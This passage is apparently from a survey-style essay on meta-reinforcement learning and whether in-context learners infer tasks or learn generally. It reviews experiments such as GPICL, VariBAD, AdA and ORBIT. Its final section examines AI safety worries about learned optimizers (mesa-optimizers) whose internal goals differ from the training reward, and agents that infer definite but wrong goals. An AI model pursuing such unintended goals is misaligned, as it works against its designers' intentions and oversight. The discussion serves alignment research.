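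The random projection probably explains much of the transfer. A matrix for 784 pixels contains 614,656 random numbers, far too many for the transformer to work out from 99 images. It can't undo the projection, so knowing what digits look like helps little. It could still find the earlier images most similar to the new one and copy their label. That would also work on clothing, or on any dataset where images with similar pixels usually have the same label.

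This is general learning over a much wider range than the training tasks, but it has limits. GPICL did poorly on CIFAR-10, where photographs of the same kind of object often have very different pixels. Accuracy rose to about 45% when the researchers first passed the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and disguised its output instead of the raw pixels. The transformer had still trained only on digits, so the improvement came from the better description of the images.

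### Memory and the number of weights

When a network is trained with SGD, what it learns is stored in its weights. A network with frozen weights has to keep everything it learns about a new task in its memory. In an LSTM, this memory is the hidden state. In a transformer, it is the representations of all earlier items in the sequence, so it grows with the sequence.

General learning needs much more memory than task identification. A network needs only 13 bits to record which of 8,192 known tasks it has been given, because its weights can store the rest. For an unfamiliar task, it has to retain information from the labelled examples.

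The researchers tested this with four kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, at a range of memory sizes. Memory size predicted accuracy better than the number of weights did. Networks with equal memory reached similar accuracy even though their numbers of weights were very different. In an LSTM, doubling the hidden state roughly quadruples the recurrent weights, so an LSTM can have many weights but little memory.

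One of the test datasets paired random inputs with random labels. No rule connects them, so a network can presumably succeed only by remembering pairs that repeat. GPICL scored 100% and the LSTM scored 58.7%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning*, that the number of weights alone may not be crucial, and they suggest enlarging contexts and memory instead. Memory could partly explain why newer agents acquired more general learning algorithms than the early recurrent ones, a question that Moeini and colleagues left open.

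### Stuck before learning begins

Training on more tasks also lengthened a plateau in learning. In one run, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the transformer picked up small biases in its training data, and its loss on unseen tasks rose slightly. Using a larger batch of tasks at each training step shortened the plateau. Some runs with very many tasks were still on the plateau when training ended at 50,000 steps. A network that fails to generalise after diverse training may therefore need more training.

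Using the same shuffling of the labels for part of every batch removed the plateau. The transformer memorised this easier part first and then went on to general learning. In linear regression and in OmniRL's tasks, however, some networks had generalised first and memorised later. When a general solution is hard to find, a network may need to start with some memorisation.

### Generally Learning Agents

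In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) combined random projections with a version of Algorithm Distillation and called the result Generally Learning Agents (GLAs). The method has four steps.

1. Train an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and record its experience as it improves.
2. Keep only some stages of the recording. With a gap of 3, for example, the transformer sees experience from the policy after 0, 3, 6 and 9 updates, so improvement looks faster than it was.
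3. Multiply the observations and actions by random matrices to create many tasks, leaving the rewards unchanged. Every observation becomes a list of 64 numbers and every action a list of 16, whatever the robot.
4. Train a transformer on these histories and test it with frozen weights, as in Algorithm Distillation.

The fixed list lengths allow one network to control robots with different sensors and joints.

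In Kirsch's thesis, a larger gap made the transformer learn faster in a grid of nine squares. At the extreme, where every training target was an action from the best policy, the transformer simply learned that policy.

Without projections, the agents showed clear task inference. In one benchmark, the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earns reward for walking either forwards or backwards, and the agent has to find out which. An agent trained on only one direction didn't learn the other. An agent trained on both could adapt to either, although in some runs it chose the wrong direction and didn't switch.

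Kirsch and colleagues then trained a transformer on projected recordings of the Ant alone. Its returns rose with experience on three robots it had never controlled: Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Cartpole. It tended to improve after less experience than PPO needed, but it stopped improving early and ended with much lower returns. In a 2023 talk, Kirsch and colleagues described the results as early and the method as distilling an accelerated PPO into a transformer.

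The Reacher, HalfCheetah and Cartpole tests are closer to what Sam Marks asked for than a new goal square in the Dark Room, because the body, the sensors and the objective all change. But the gains are hard to interpret. HalfCheetah's returns rose from roughly −200 to −100, while PPO reached about 2,000. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort, so a robot that stayed still would score about zero. The agent could therefore have improved its score this much just by moving more gently. Reacher's reward also penalizes effort.

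The transformer could have learned to do this from the recordings, regardless of the reward. PPO agents usually act less randomly as they improve, and a transformer that copied only this trend would also act less randomly over time. Giving the transformer false rewards would test this explanation. If its returns still rose, it could not have been learning from reward.

### The argument on LessWrong

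GLAs became a test case in a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argued that a frozen transformer can't realistically reproduce a learning algorithm that changes its own weights over millions of steps, even after training on recordings of that algorithm. He was already wary of Algorithm Distillation because of Marks's objection in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*.

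The commenter glazgogabgolab offered GLAs as a possible counterexample. In response to the criticism that such studies use training and test tasks that are too similar, the commenter pointed out that the GLA had trained on one robot and adapted to very different ones. The commenter admitted that it was more debatable whether the tasks were too simple.

Byrnes asked whether a GLA had ever done much better than its teacher's best recorded performance in the same environment. He proposed stopping the recordings well before PPO finished improving and checking whether the transformer kept improving past that point, as PPO would. He also complained that the PPO results looked poor, that the graphs lacked baselines such as a random or motionless robot, and that the code wasn't public.

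The commenter first cited a graph of the Ant in which the GLA's returns climbed far above a flat curve, which he and Byrnes both took to be the PPO teacher. Byrnes replied that a transformer can't learn to improve by imitating a teacher that isn't improving, so the recordings must have covered many more episodes than the 31 on the graph. The commenter had assumed this too, since a gap of 8 requires a PPO run about eight times as long. The GLA could then have learned the good behaviour that PPO reached later. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't show the GLA surpassing its teacher.

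Kirsch's thesis labels the flat curve "Random policy". If the workshop paper's graph shows the same data, the curve doesn't show PPO's performance, and the graph doesn't compare the student with the teacher.

The commenter was less confident but still thought the results on other robots showed more than copying. These results answer part of Byrnes's objection, since the recordings contained no good behaviour on Reacher or HalfCheetah for the agent to copy. They don't meet his request for an agent that discovers a better strategy than any it has seen. General learning doesn't require this, because an agent could learn on many kinds of task and still do worse than PPO on each. The most useful missing evidence for general learning is the comparison with a motionless robot.

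The commenter also pointed to OmniRL, from Wang, Shao and colleagues, which has public code and adapts to tasks its generator didn't produce, but acknowledged that it doesn't outperform a good PPO agent. Another participant reported that an LSTM trained to imitate UCB on bandits for 50 steps kept learning until step 100. Byrnes maintained that nobody had shown the kind of in-context reinforcement learning that matters, in which an agent works out complicated new behaviour that no one demonstrated.

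### Random projections without a teacher

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group, avoids the question of copying by training the agent on reward. It used RL² with random projections on six simulated control tasks. Each episode drew one task and a new pair of projections, and the agent received no task label. The agent's network was a structured state space model, a type of recurrent network that trains efficiently on long sequences. This model learned faster than an LSTM and reached higher returns.

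Lu and colleagues then tested the agent on five held-out tasks without further training. It transferred well to some tasks with unfamiliar rewards and dynamics but failed to swing up a pendulum, the task they describe as completely unseen, with new observations, actions and rewards. The failure suggests that the agent depended on similarities to its training tasks. Poor exploration may also have contributed, since OmniRL had trouble with a pendulum too.

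Lu and colleagues write that the agent must infer which environment it is in from the reward and the disguised dynamics. This is a form of task inference, but matching the environment to a list of training tasks would not be enough, because every test used new projections. In a simpler experiment, they trained agents for 16 attempts on each randomly projected Cartpole and tested them for 32. The state space model kept doing well after the sixteenth attempt, while an ordinary recurrent network seemed to have overfitted to the training length.

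How the projections relate to one another also matters. Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025), in *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built them by multiplying a few random matrices in different orders. For example, four matrices in sequences of three give 64 projections, and two sequences that begin with the same matrices share part of their transformation. Agents trained this way generalised better across environments than agents trained with the same number of possible projections drawn independently. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the shared structure biases the network towards representations suited to tasks with branching futures.

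## RL² agents on tasks outside their training distribution

Lu and colleagues' agent may have failed on the pendulum because it relied on task inference or because it explored badly. Such failures are easier to diagnose in an agent designed to infer its task.

### An agent built to infer its task

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of an RL² agent between separate networks. An encoder reads the history and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of a few numbers, m, that represent the task. A policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, receives this output and the current state. A decoder, used only during training, learns to predict all the states and rewards of the trial from m, including those still to come.

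The encoder and decoder train to maximise

E_q [ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ_t) ‖ q(m | τ_{t−1}) )

where q(m | τ_t) is the encoder's distribution after t steps and τ is the whole trial. The first term is high when m predicts the trial well. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises every change from the encoder's previous distribution, so a change has to improve the predictions enough to pay for itself. The previous distribution acts as the prior and the new one as the posterior. Without the decoder and this objective, VariBAD would be essentially an RL² agent.

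Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden goal that could be anywhere except around the starting corner. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from its second episode it matches an agent that knows where the goal is. Posterior sampling often revisits squares it has already ruled out and needs six episodes to match the informed agent. VariBAD searched almost like the Bayes-optimal agent and matched the informed agent from the third episode. The decoder's predictions showed this inference, with the predicted chance of a reward falling to zero on each square the agent had visited.

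Zintgraf and colleagues warned that on out-of-distribution tasks, the encoder is likely to infer the wrong thing, because its prior or its updates don't fit the new task, and the policy is likely to be unable to interpret the encoder's unfamiliar output. For example, if the goal were right beside the starting corner, where no training goal ever was, the encoder would never have processed a reward there. Its output could be almost anything, and the policy would never have learned what to do with it. They thought that such tasks might require further training of all the networks, and suggested that bad predictions from the decoder could reveal that a task is out of distribution.

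### New directions and speeds

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues tested this warning on VariBAD, RL² and MAML in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021). An algorithm is consistent if it would find the best solution to any task given unlimited data. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent and RL² and VariBAD as inconsistent.

To measure what happens with limited data, Xiong and colleagues defined a consistency score for each new task:

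score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

R_adapted is the return of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted to the task, R_untrained is the return of a network with random initial weights, and R_scratch is the return of the same kind of network after ordinary training on that task alone. An agent that does as well as one trained from scratch scores 1, and an agent that does no better than an untrained network scores 0.

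In the simplest tasks, the agent started at the centre of a circle with a hidden goal on its edge. Each agent trained on goals in one quarter of the circle and was then tested on goals in another. In a second version, the agent received a reward only when it was close to the goal. In the other tasks, agents controlled simulated robots. Agents controlling HalfCheetah trained to run at speeds within one of six ranges, three of them backwards, and were then tested on a different range or on running as far as possible in one direction. In the hardest test, an agent trained on HalfCheetah had to control the four-legged Ant, or the other way round.

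Xiong and colleagues ran RL² and VariBAD in two ways. In the first, the weights stayed frozen and the agents adapted in context. In the second, the weights continued to train on the new task, as MAML's always do, for 2 to 10 million steps.

| Agent | Goals in a new quarter | New quarter, reward only near the goal | New speed range | From set speeds to running far | Between HalfCheetah and Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
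| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RL², retrained | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, retrained | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Only the two rows with frozen weights concern in-context adaptation. The high scores in the lower rows come from retraining. They show that a meta-trained network is a reasonable starting point for further learning, but not that it contains a general learning procedure.

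The frozen agents hardly adapted. Their partial success at running far is little evidence of adaptation, because an agent that has learned to run forwards at a set speed already earns some reward when the new task is to run forwards.

The negative scores are more informative. In the first task, the reward is minus the distance to the goal. An agent that stays at the centre is 1 away from the goal, while one that walks to the opposite side of the circle ends up 2 away. A confident wrong guess therefore earns less reward than doing nothing, and the frozen agents did worse than untrained networks. The narrow agent also guessed confidently and wrongly on the slot machine that paid at a rate of 0.6. VariBAD did the same when it had trained on goals to the left and the new goal was to the right. With frozen weights, it followed a fixed path to the left and explored nowhere else.

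MAML failed on that task too. It searched only the region where its training goals had been, so every reward was zero and its weights never changed. Its update procedure can in principle work on any task, but it needed data that the agent never collected. VariBAD did better when it retrained, though the improvement was apparently accidental. Updates to the encoder changed the policy's input, which made the agent wander, sometimes in the right direction.

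The frozen agents had only a few episodes in each new task, so a slow general learner would also have scored close to 0, though not −0.49. However, each agent had trained on a quarter of a circle or a narrow range of speeds, and the transformers trained on small spherical caps of regression tasks also failed outside them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that narrow meta-training produces task inference, but it has little bearing on agents with broad training.

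### Feeding value estimates to the network

If an RL² network doesn't learn a general procedure, a designer can supply one. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) did this in *RL³*. At every step, an ordinary reinforcement learning routine estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The routine builds tables of transitions and rewards from the data collected in the current task and plans with them. The network receives these estimates, counts of how often it has tried each action, and the usual history.

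These estimates don't depend on the training tasks. With enough exploration, they approach the true values on any task, and they summarise a history of any length in a few numbers. The network can rely on its own task inference early on, when the estimates are poor, and on the estimates later.

Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with an RL² agent that used a transformer. On bandits with five machines and 500 pulls, the two earned similar average rewards of 393.2 and 392.1. When the payout rates came from a different distribution, RL³ earned 434.9 and RL² earned 430.2. In decision problems with ten states, they performed similarly up to 500 steps. With more steps, RL³ continued to improve while RL² got worse, both on problems like those in training and on problems with more predictable transitions.

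Both changes keep the tasks within the training family, as this reference uses the term. The new bandits still have fixed payout rates between 0 and 1, and the original generator of decision problems could have produced any table of transition probabilities. The test changed how common different tasks were, and an exact Bayesian agent could adapt to that change given enough data.

The largest differences between RL² and RL³ appeared in grids of up to 13 by 13 squares with obstacles, slippery squares and squares that end the episode. Bhatia and colleagues trained both agents on one mix of grids and tested them on others, such as grids with denser obstacles or goals only in the corners. RL³ did much better on every variation. When movement on ordinary squares was fully predictable, both agents improved, but RL³ gained 80% more points than RL².

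RL³ also far outperformed RL² on the kind of 13 by 13 grid that both agents had trained on, so narrow training tasks can't fully explain RL²'s weakness. The RL² network had not learned to plan well in large grids. It failed to approximate the Bayes-optimal agent, and that failure would persist even if the test tasks matched the training tasks exactly.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In the same year, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team took the opposite approach and relied on a very large number of tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz's survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the resulting agent, AdA, as the endpoint of a line of research that began with MAML and RL².

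*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand 2.0, which it sees through a camera. Each task combines a world, with its terrain and objects, and a game, which consists of a goal and a set of production rules. When certain objects meet a condition, a production rule replaces them with others. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent receives a coded description of its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment to find out which objects to combine.

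AdA used RL² training with a transformer. Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, built from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, out of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts.

The first test used 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of them, and it kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice the maximum in training. The second test used 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players over the first few attempts, although the players reported that the controls lagged. In one task, where the wrong pair of objects disappears when combined, AdA tried different combinations until it found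 one that worked, then repeated it faster in its remaining attempts.

In 2023 this was the strongest evidence that meta-training on reward could produce an agent that experiments with unfamiliar rules. The agent could hardly have stored a list of 25 billion tasks in its weights, and the test tasks would not have been on it anyway. But all the test tasks combined the same kinds of object, goal and rule as the training tasks. The 1,000 random tasks were strictly unseen, and the hand-designed ones arranged the same building blocks in ways people find natural. An agent would pass both tests if it had learned how production rules work and then inferred which rules were in force.

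AdA's failure on the Spacer Tool task, which people solved, suggests that it depended heavily on what was common in training. The task requires the player to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. XLand's rules allow such a task, so it was within the training family, but training did very little to teach the skill, much as training on ordinary coins does little to teach a network about the one coin in 100,000.

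AdA did better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. The smaller pool contained only 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, so its tasks overlapped heavily. The gain from the larger pool was greater for the larger of two networks, which the team takes as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool. Memory mattered too. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand, while one that could look back at its stored past states did almost as well as a transformer. This gives some support to the idea that memory separates the newer agents from the early ones.

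### Varying environments and rewards separately

AdA's tasks varied in their worlds, goals and rules all at once, so we can't tell from its results which kind of variety an RL² agent needs. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) separated two kinds of variety in a problem called ColorGrid.

The agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid in which every cell gives a different reward, and it has to find the best cell and stay there. It can't see its true position because a hidden permutation relabels the cells, so a step across a boundary seems to take it to an unrelated place. Each permutation defines one environment, and more than 10¹²⁰ are possible. A second table, independent of the permutation, sets the rewards. The agent gets six episodes of 80 steps with each combination of permutation and reward table.

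Grigsby and colleagues compared RL² with behaviour foundation models, which train without any rewards. Such a model learns a list of features φ(s) for every state s and a policy for every list of weights z. The policy for z is the one that earns the most if the reward in state s is

r(s) = φ(s) · z

which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. When the agent meets a real task, it fits z to the rewards it has seen by linear regression and follows the matching policy. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. It is task inference with a formula that people chose, and its prior covers every reward that the features can express.

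When trained in a single environment, the behaviour foundation model adapted to new reward functions without having trained on any. Its performance collapsed when training included several environments, because its design gave it no way to identify which one it was in. RL² generalised better with more environments and with more reward functions, but it closed the gap between training tasks and held-out tasks only when it had many of both.

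Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to RL², because it had to learn from recordings of random actions. In a 5 by 5 version of the grid, RL² did substantially better when it collected its own data.

The held-out rewards in ColorGrid came from the same distribution as the training rewards. For out-of-distribution tests, Grigsby and colleagues built a combined agent, MetaBFM, which first infers its environment from the history. It can then either follow rewards as an RL² agent does or fit z by regression. They trained it to reach hidden goals on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course, but left out every goal in the upper-left quarter. On those goals, the regression mode did much better than ordinary RL² and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, after training with only three.

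A two-legged walker gave a similar result. The agent trained on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints and friction, but always with the same reward for walking forwards. When the reward was instead for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, ordinary RL² did not respond to the change, while the regression mode improved over successive episodes. RL²'s failure is unsurprising, because an agent rewarded only for walking forwards can do well in training while ignoring the reward.

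In both experiments, only the mode that did explicit task inference handled unfamiliar rewards well. The designers had given it a very wide prior over rewards, so the agent did not need a general learning procedure of its own to handle rewards it had not trained on.

The advantage has limits, because an agent can infer a new objective and still lack the skill to achieve it. Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 45 of the 50 kinds of robot-arm task in MetaWorld, and it failed on the five held-out kinds in both modes. The regression mode did succeed with a new reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point, but the researchers had chosen points that the robot already visited while exploring.

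### Whether the test requires context at all

The walker in training could ignore the reward. It may also have been able to ignore much of its history, even though its body changed from task to task, if its current posture and speed already revealed enough about the body. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (October 2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, developed a way to measure this. They call the quantity predictive headroom:

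headroom = E [ KL( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Here θ is the hidden setting that changes between tasks, such as wind, and T_θ gives the probabilities of the next state s′ when θ is known. T̄ is the average of these probabilities over all settings, weighted by each setting's probability given only the current state s and action a. Headroom is therefore the most that knowing θ could improve the prediction of the next state.

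Suppose a wind blows either left or right, with equal probability, and always moves the agent by one square. If the agent's position gives no information about the wind's direction, the headroom is log 2, or 0.69. But an agent that has been drifting for a while will usually be on the side the wind blows towards. If one direction is 95% likely given its position, the headroom falls to 0.20.

Smirnov and colleagues measured headroom in three simulated environments with a randomly acting agent. In a grid with a random wind, headroom was 0.871 when they weighted every interior square equally and treated all winds as equally likely. It fell to 0.620 when they weighted squares by how often the agent visited them, and to 0.077 when they also accounted for what those squares revealed about the wind. When they moved the agent to a random square every two steps to stop drift from building up, headroom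 rose to 0.723.

In another grid, each action failed with a hidden probability. The headroom there was only 0.055, this time because the settings made little difference to any single step. Even with every square and setting weighted equally, it was 0.062.

In either grid, an agent with no memory could predict almost as well as one with perfect knowledge, so a meta-trained agent's success there on new settings wouldn't be evidence of task inference or general learning. ColorGrid doesn't have this weakness, because almost every move across a boundary is unpredictable to an agent that hasn't worked out the permutation. The weakness also doesn't affect AdA's improvement from one attempt to the next, which has to come from memory because each attempt starts from nearly the same state.

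The measure covers only single-step prediction and leaves out rewards, so a hidden goal could make memory essential even where the headroom is zero. Smirnov and colleagues also did not train any policies, and a skilled agent would visit different states from a random one.

### Games that a language model already knows

Language models complicate the question further, because they have already learned about many tasks before meta-training begins. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the RL² idea to Qwen3, a family of open models, with a method called ORBIT. The model plays the same instance of a game three times, with the transcript of earlier episodes in its context. Its reward is the number of episodes it wins.

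The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and Rock-Paper-Scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. The test games were a maze in which the model sees only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, in which it has three guesses per episode to find a secret three-digit code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues compared ORBIT with the original model and with a model that had trained on the same games one episode at a time. The table gives the win rate in the third episode for each version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

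| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A version with 14 billion parameters matched the average score across the two games of GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from December 2025. The comparison somewhat favors ORBIT because, for their larger models, Lin, Zhu and colleagues report the training checkpoint that did best in the third episodes of the test games.

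Qwen3's training data almost certainly included text about Mastermind and mazes. The prompt also names Mastermind, gives its rules and includes an instruction to use what was learned in earlier episodes. But all three versions in the table started with the same knowledge and received the same prompt, so neither can explain the differences between them. In Mastermind, the whole gain came from training across episodes. In the maze, single-episode training accounts for 0.23 of the total gain of 0.33.

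Meta-training therefore explains the improvement, but it is less clear what the model learned. It may have acquired a new way of learning from experience, or it may equally have acquired a tendency to reread the transcript and apply strategies it already had. Some of the evidence fits the second explanation well. In one maze, the trained model noted where its first two attempts had gone wrong and chose a different route, which requires no new learning procedure. After a failed first episode, ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 1.64 for the original model and 4.11 for the model trained on single episodes. Most of this exploration therefore didn't depend on training across episodes.

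The test games are also less foreign than their names suggest. Wordle and Mastermind both ask the player to guess a hidden sequence using feedback about which items are right and which are in the wrong place. Lin, Zhu and colleagues deliberately tested on new games, whereas many earlier studies had only moved a goal, and this is a real advance over the Dark Room. But the prompt explains the rules of each game, so the model only has to discover one code or one map from a family that the prompt has described.

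The version of Mastermind that ORBIT played has only 120 possible codes. If the code stays the same across episodes, as the prompt implies, a careful player would normally have worked it out from the six guesses in the first two episodes. ORBIT still lost about 40% of third episodes, so its inference was far from exact even on a completely specified task.

Hoppmann and Scholz observe that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell whether the abilities of large models amount to genuine meta-learning. One simple check for ORBIT would be to delete the earlier episodes from the transcript before the model plays the third. This would separate what the model learned about the particular code or maze from its general skill at the game. A harder test would use newly invented games with no names or stated rules, so the model would have to learn from wins and losses what each game rewards.

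## What each account implies about learned goals

An agent that used wins and losses to work out what a new game rewards, and then played to win, would seem to have a goal. AI safety researchers worry that training could produce agents with goals their designers didn't intend. Which account is correct matters to this concern because an agent that recognises training tasks would bring different goals to a new situation than an agent that learns new tasks.

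### Learned optimizers and Sharkey's argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that does this. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training, and it may differ from the reward that training maximised.

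Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective a network uses internally from its behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, so finding one doesn't show that a system is an optimizer.

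Lee Sharkey argued that learned optimizers are the normal result of reinforcement learning in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post for the AI safety company of that name. He lists four conditions under which an agent learns an inner reinforcement learning algorithm, as RL² agents do:

1. Its observations carry information about reward.
2. Its observations carry information about its past actions.
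3. It has a memory that persists over time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two conditions let the agent judge whether its actions brought it closer to reward, and memory lets it build on those judgements. Variation between tasks makes this worth learning. Sharkey argues that ordinary training usually meets all four conditions. Capable agents tend to have memory, and an agent without it can store information in its surroundings. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies or the agent's actions are partly random.

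The fourth condition is too easy to meet. If the starting position varies but the agent can see where it is, it has nothing to infer from earlier steps. Even in Smirnov and colleagues' grids, which had hidden settings, an agent without memory could predict almost as well as one that had access to them. An inner learning algorithm also needn't be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A network that predicts coin flips from its counts of heads and tails is learning about the coin without doing any search.

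Sharkey doesn't consider an inner learning algorithm dangerous in itself. His concern is planning, and his main theoretical reason to expect it is a formula he takes from Ortega and colleagues:

P(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

Here P(a | x, M) is the probability that action a is optimal in task M, given the record x. An agent could approximate the sum through a process resembling planning, in which it considers a few likely tasks, predicts the consequences of its actions in each, and chooses the action that does best overall.

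This is the formula for posterior sampling, though, and RL² agents train on return. Their ideal action is the one that maximises

Σ_M P(M | x) Q(x, a, M)

where Q is the reward the agent can still expect in task M if it takes action a and then makes the best use of what it learns. In the problem with eleven slot machines and five pulls, the first formula never selects the eleventh machine. The second gives it a value of 20.6 as a first pull, compared with 17.4 for any other machine. The correct formula therefore looks further ahead than Sharkey's, which helps his case. But training can do the calculation in advance and leave the network with a simple rule to pull the eleventh machine first. Sharkey accepts that agents might learn heuristics of this kind instead of planning.

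When he wrote, the evidence for learned planning came only from behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since looked inside an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Positions in the agent's memory correspond to squares of the puzzle, and the agent uses them to represent future moves and their effects. The paper concludes that the agent searches for plans using a learned model of the puzzle. This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a learned optimizer. However, the agent sees the whole puzzle, so it can plan without inferring a hidden task.

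There is less evidence of planning in networks that have to infer something hidden. Ji-An (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on a task where each of two actions leads by chance to one of two states that can give a reward. A planner would learn which state each action tends to lead to and use this to work out the better choice. The networks' choices from trial to trial instead matched a model that infers which hidden condition the task is in, and the match improved with more training. This is task inference, although the behavior can look very much like planning.

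*From Memories to Maps* describes behaviour that looks even more like planning. After seeing only a roundabout path to a reward, its transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance, often through squares it had never visited. But its computations matched neither standard planning nor standard value learning. The transformer stored intermediate results in memory as it processed the record, then retrieved them when it chose an action.

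### A stock of trained behaviours

The task inference account suggests a reply to Sharkey. If an agent only works out which training task it is in and then does what earned reward there, it is selecting among trained behaviours and has no aim beyond them. Its adaptation is then weak evidence that training produces general goal-seekers. The frozen agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments fit this description well. After training on goals in one part of a circle, they kept going to that part when the goal was elsewhere.

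But the reply leaves out exploration. An agent that knew which of the eleven slot machines paid 5 would never pull the eleventh, so pulling it isn't part of the best behaviour for any single task. The trained agent pulls it anyway, giving up reward now to earn more later. One of Kuo and colleagues' tasks also requires exploration. A cart on a track has a hidden target at either +1 or −1, and its reward is a noisy measure of its distance from the target. At the midpoint the two possible targets are equally far away, so the cart has to move before it can learn anything from the reward.

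A defender of the reply could add exploration to the set of behaviours, since training rewarded that too. This is plausible for the slot machines, where the whole policy can be stated in one sentence. It is less convincing for a large family of tasks, where the agent would need to store a separate response to each of an enormous number of possible histories. A network that handles them all probably computes something more compact, such as the reward it can expect from each option.

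A posterior over tasks provides this. Each task M has a reward function r_M, which gives the reward in each state s. After the record x, the expected reward in a state is

r̂(s) = Σ_M P(M | x) r_M(s)

In a Dark Room with 81 possible goals, each square starts with a 1/81 probability of being the goal. After the agent visits ten squares without reward, the probability is 0 for those ten and 1/71 for each of the others. The first reward raises it to 1 for that square and lowers it to 0 everywhere else. These probabilities represent the possible goals, and the agent acts on them.

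*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) shows such a representation in a trained agent. The goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, and a decoder like VariBAD's shows where the agent expects reward. The expectation starts out uniform along the semicircle and narrows as the agent searches. In another version, where the training recordings mostly showed agents that had reached their goals, the agent learned to expect reward at the first point it reached on the semicircle. Task inference can therefore give an agent a definite but wrong goal.

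These agents have a separate module for representing the task, which an ordinary RL² agent lacks. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes that an RL² network's memory plays the same role and that its output layer chooses actions based on the resulting beliefs. Kuo and colleagues found that RL² agents reached near-optimal policies on simple bandits without the compact states of an exact Bayesian agent, which counts against the simplest version of this proposal. RL² agents may still represent possible goals, but less compactly.

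Task inference is therefore compatible with goal-directed behaviour, but it limits which goals an agent can have. The expected reward r̂(s) always lies between the lowest and highest rewards that the training tasks gave in state s. For example, if no training task penalised a square, the expected reward there cannot be negative under any posterior over those tasks.

### Where a general learner gets its goal

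An agent's ability to learn in general also doesn't imply that it has a goal of its own. The UCB algorithm works on any set of slot machines with fixed payout rates, and it learns to play the ones that pay best most often. Its goal comes from the rewards it observes, so if an experimenter reversed the sign of every reward, UCB would learn to play the machines it had previously played least.

Evan Hubinger proposed a test of this in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The experimenter trains an agent with its previous reward as part of its input, then changes the reward it sees at test time. The agent should pursue the new reward if it takes its goal from its input, but should either keep pursuing the old one or fail at both if its goal is stored in its weights. RL² agents suit this test because they already receive their rewards as input. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents relied on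 their reward input, since they fell to chance without it, but removing a signal is a weaker test than replacing it with a misleading one.

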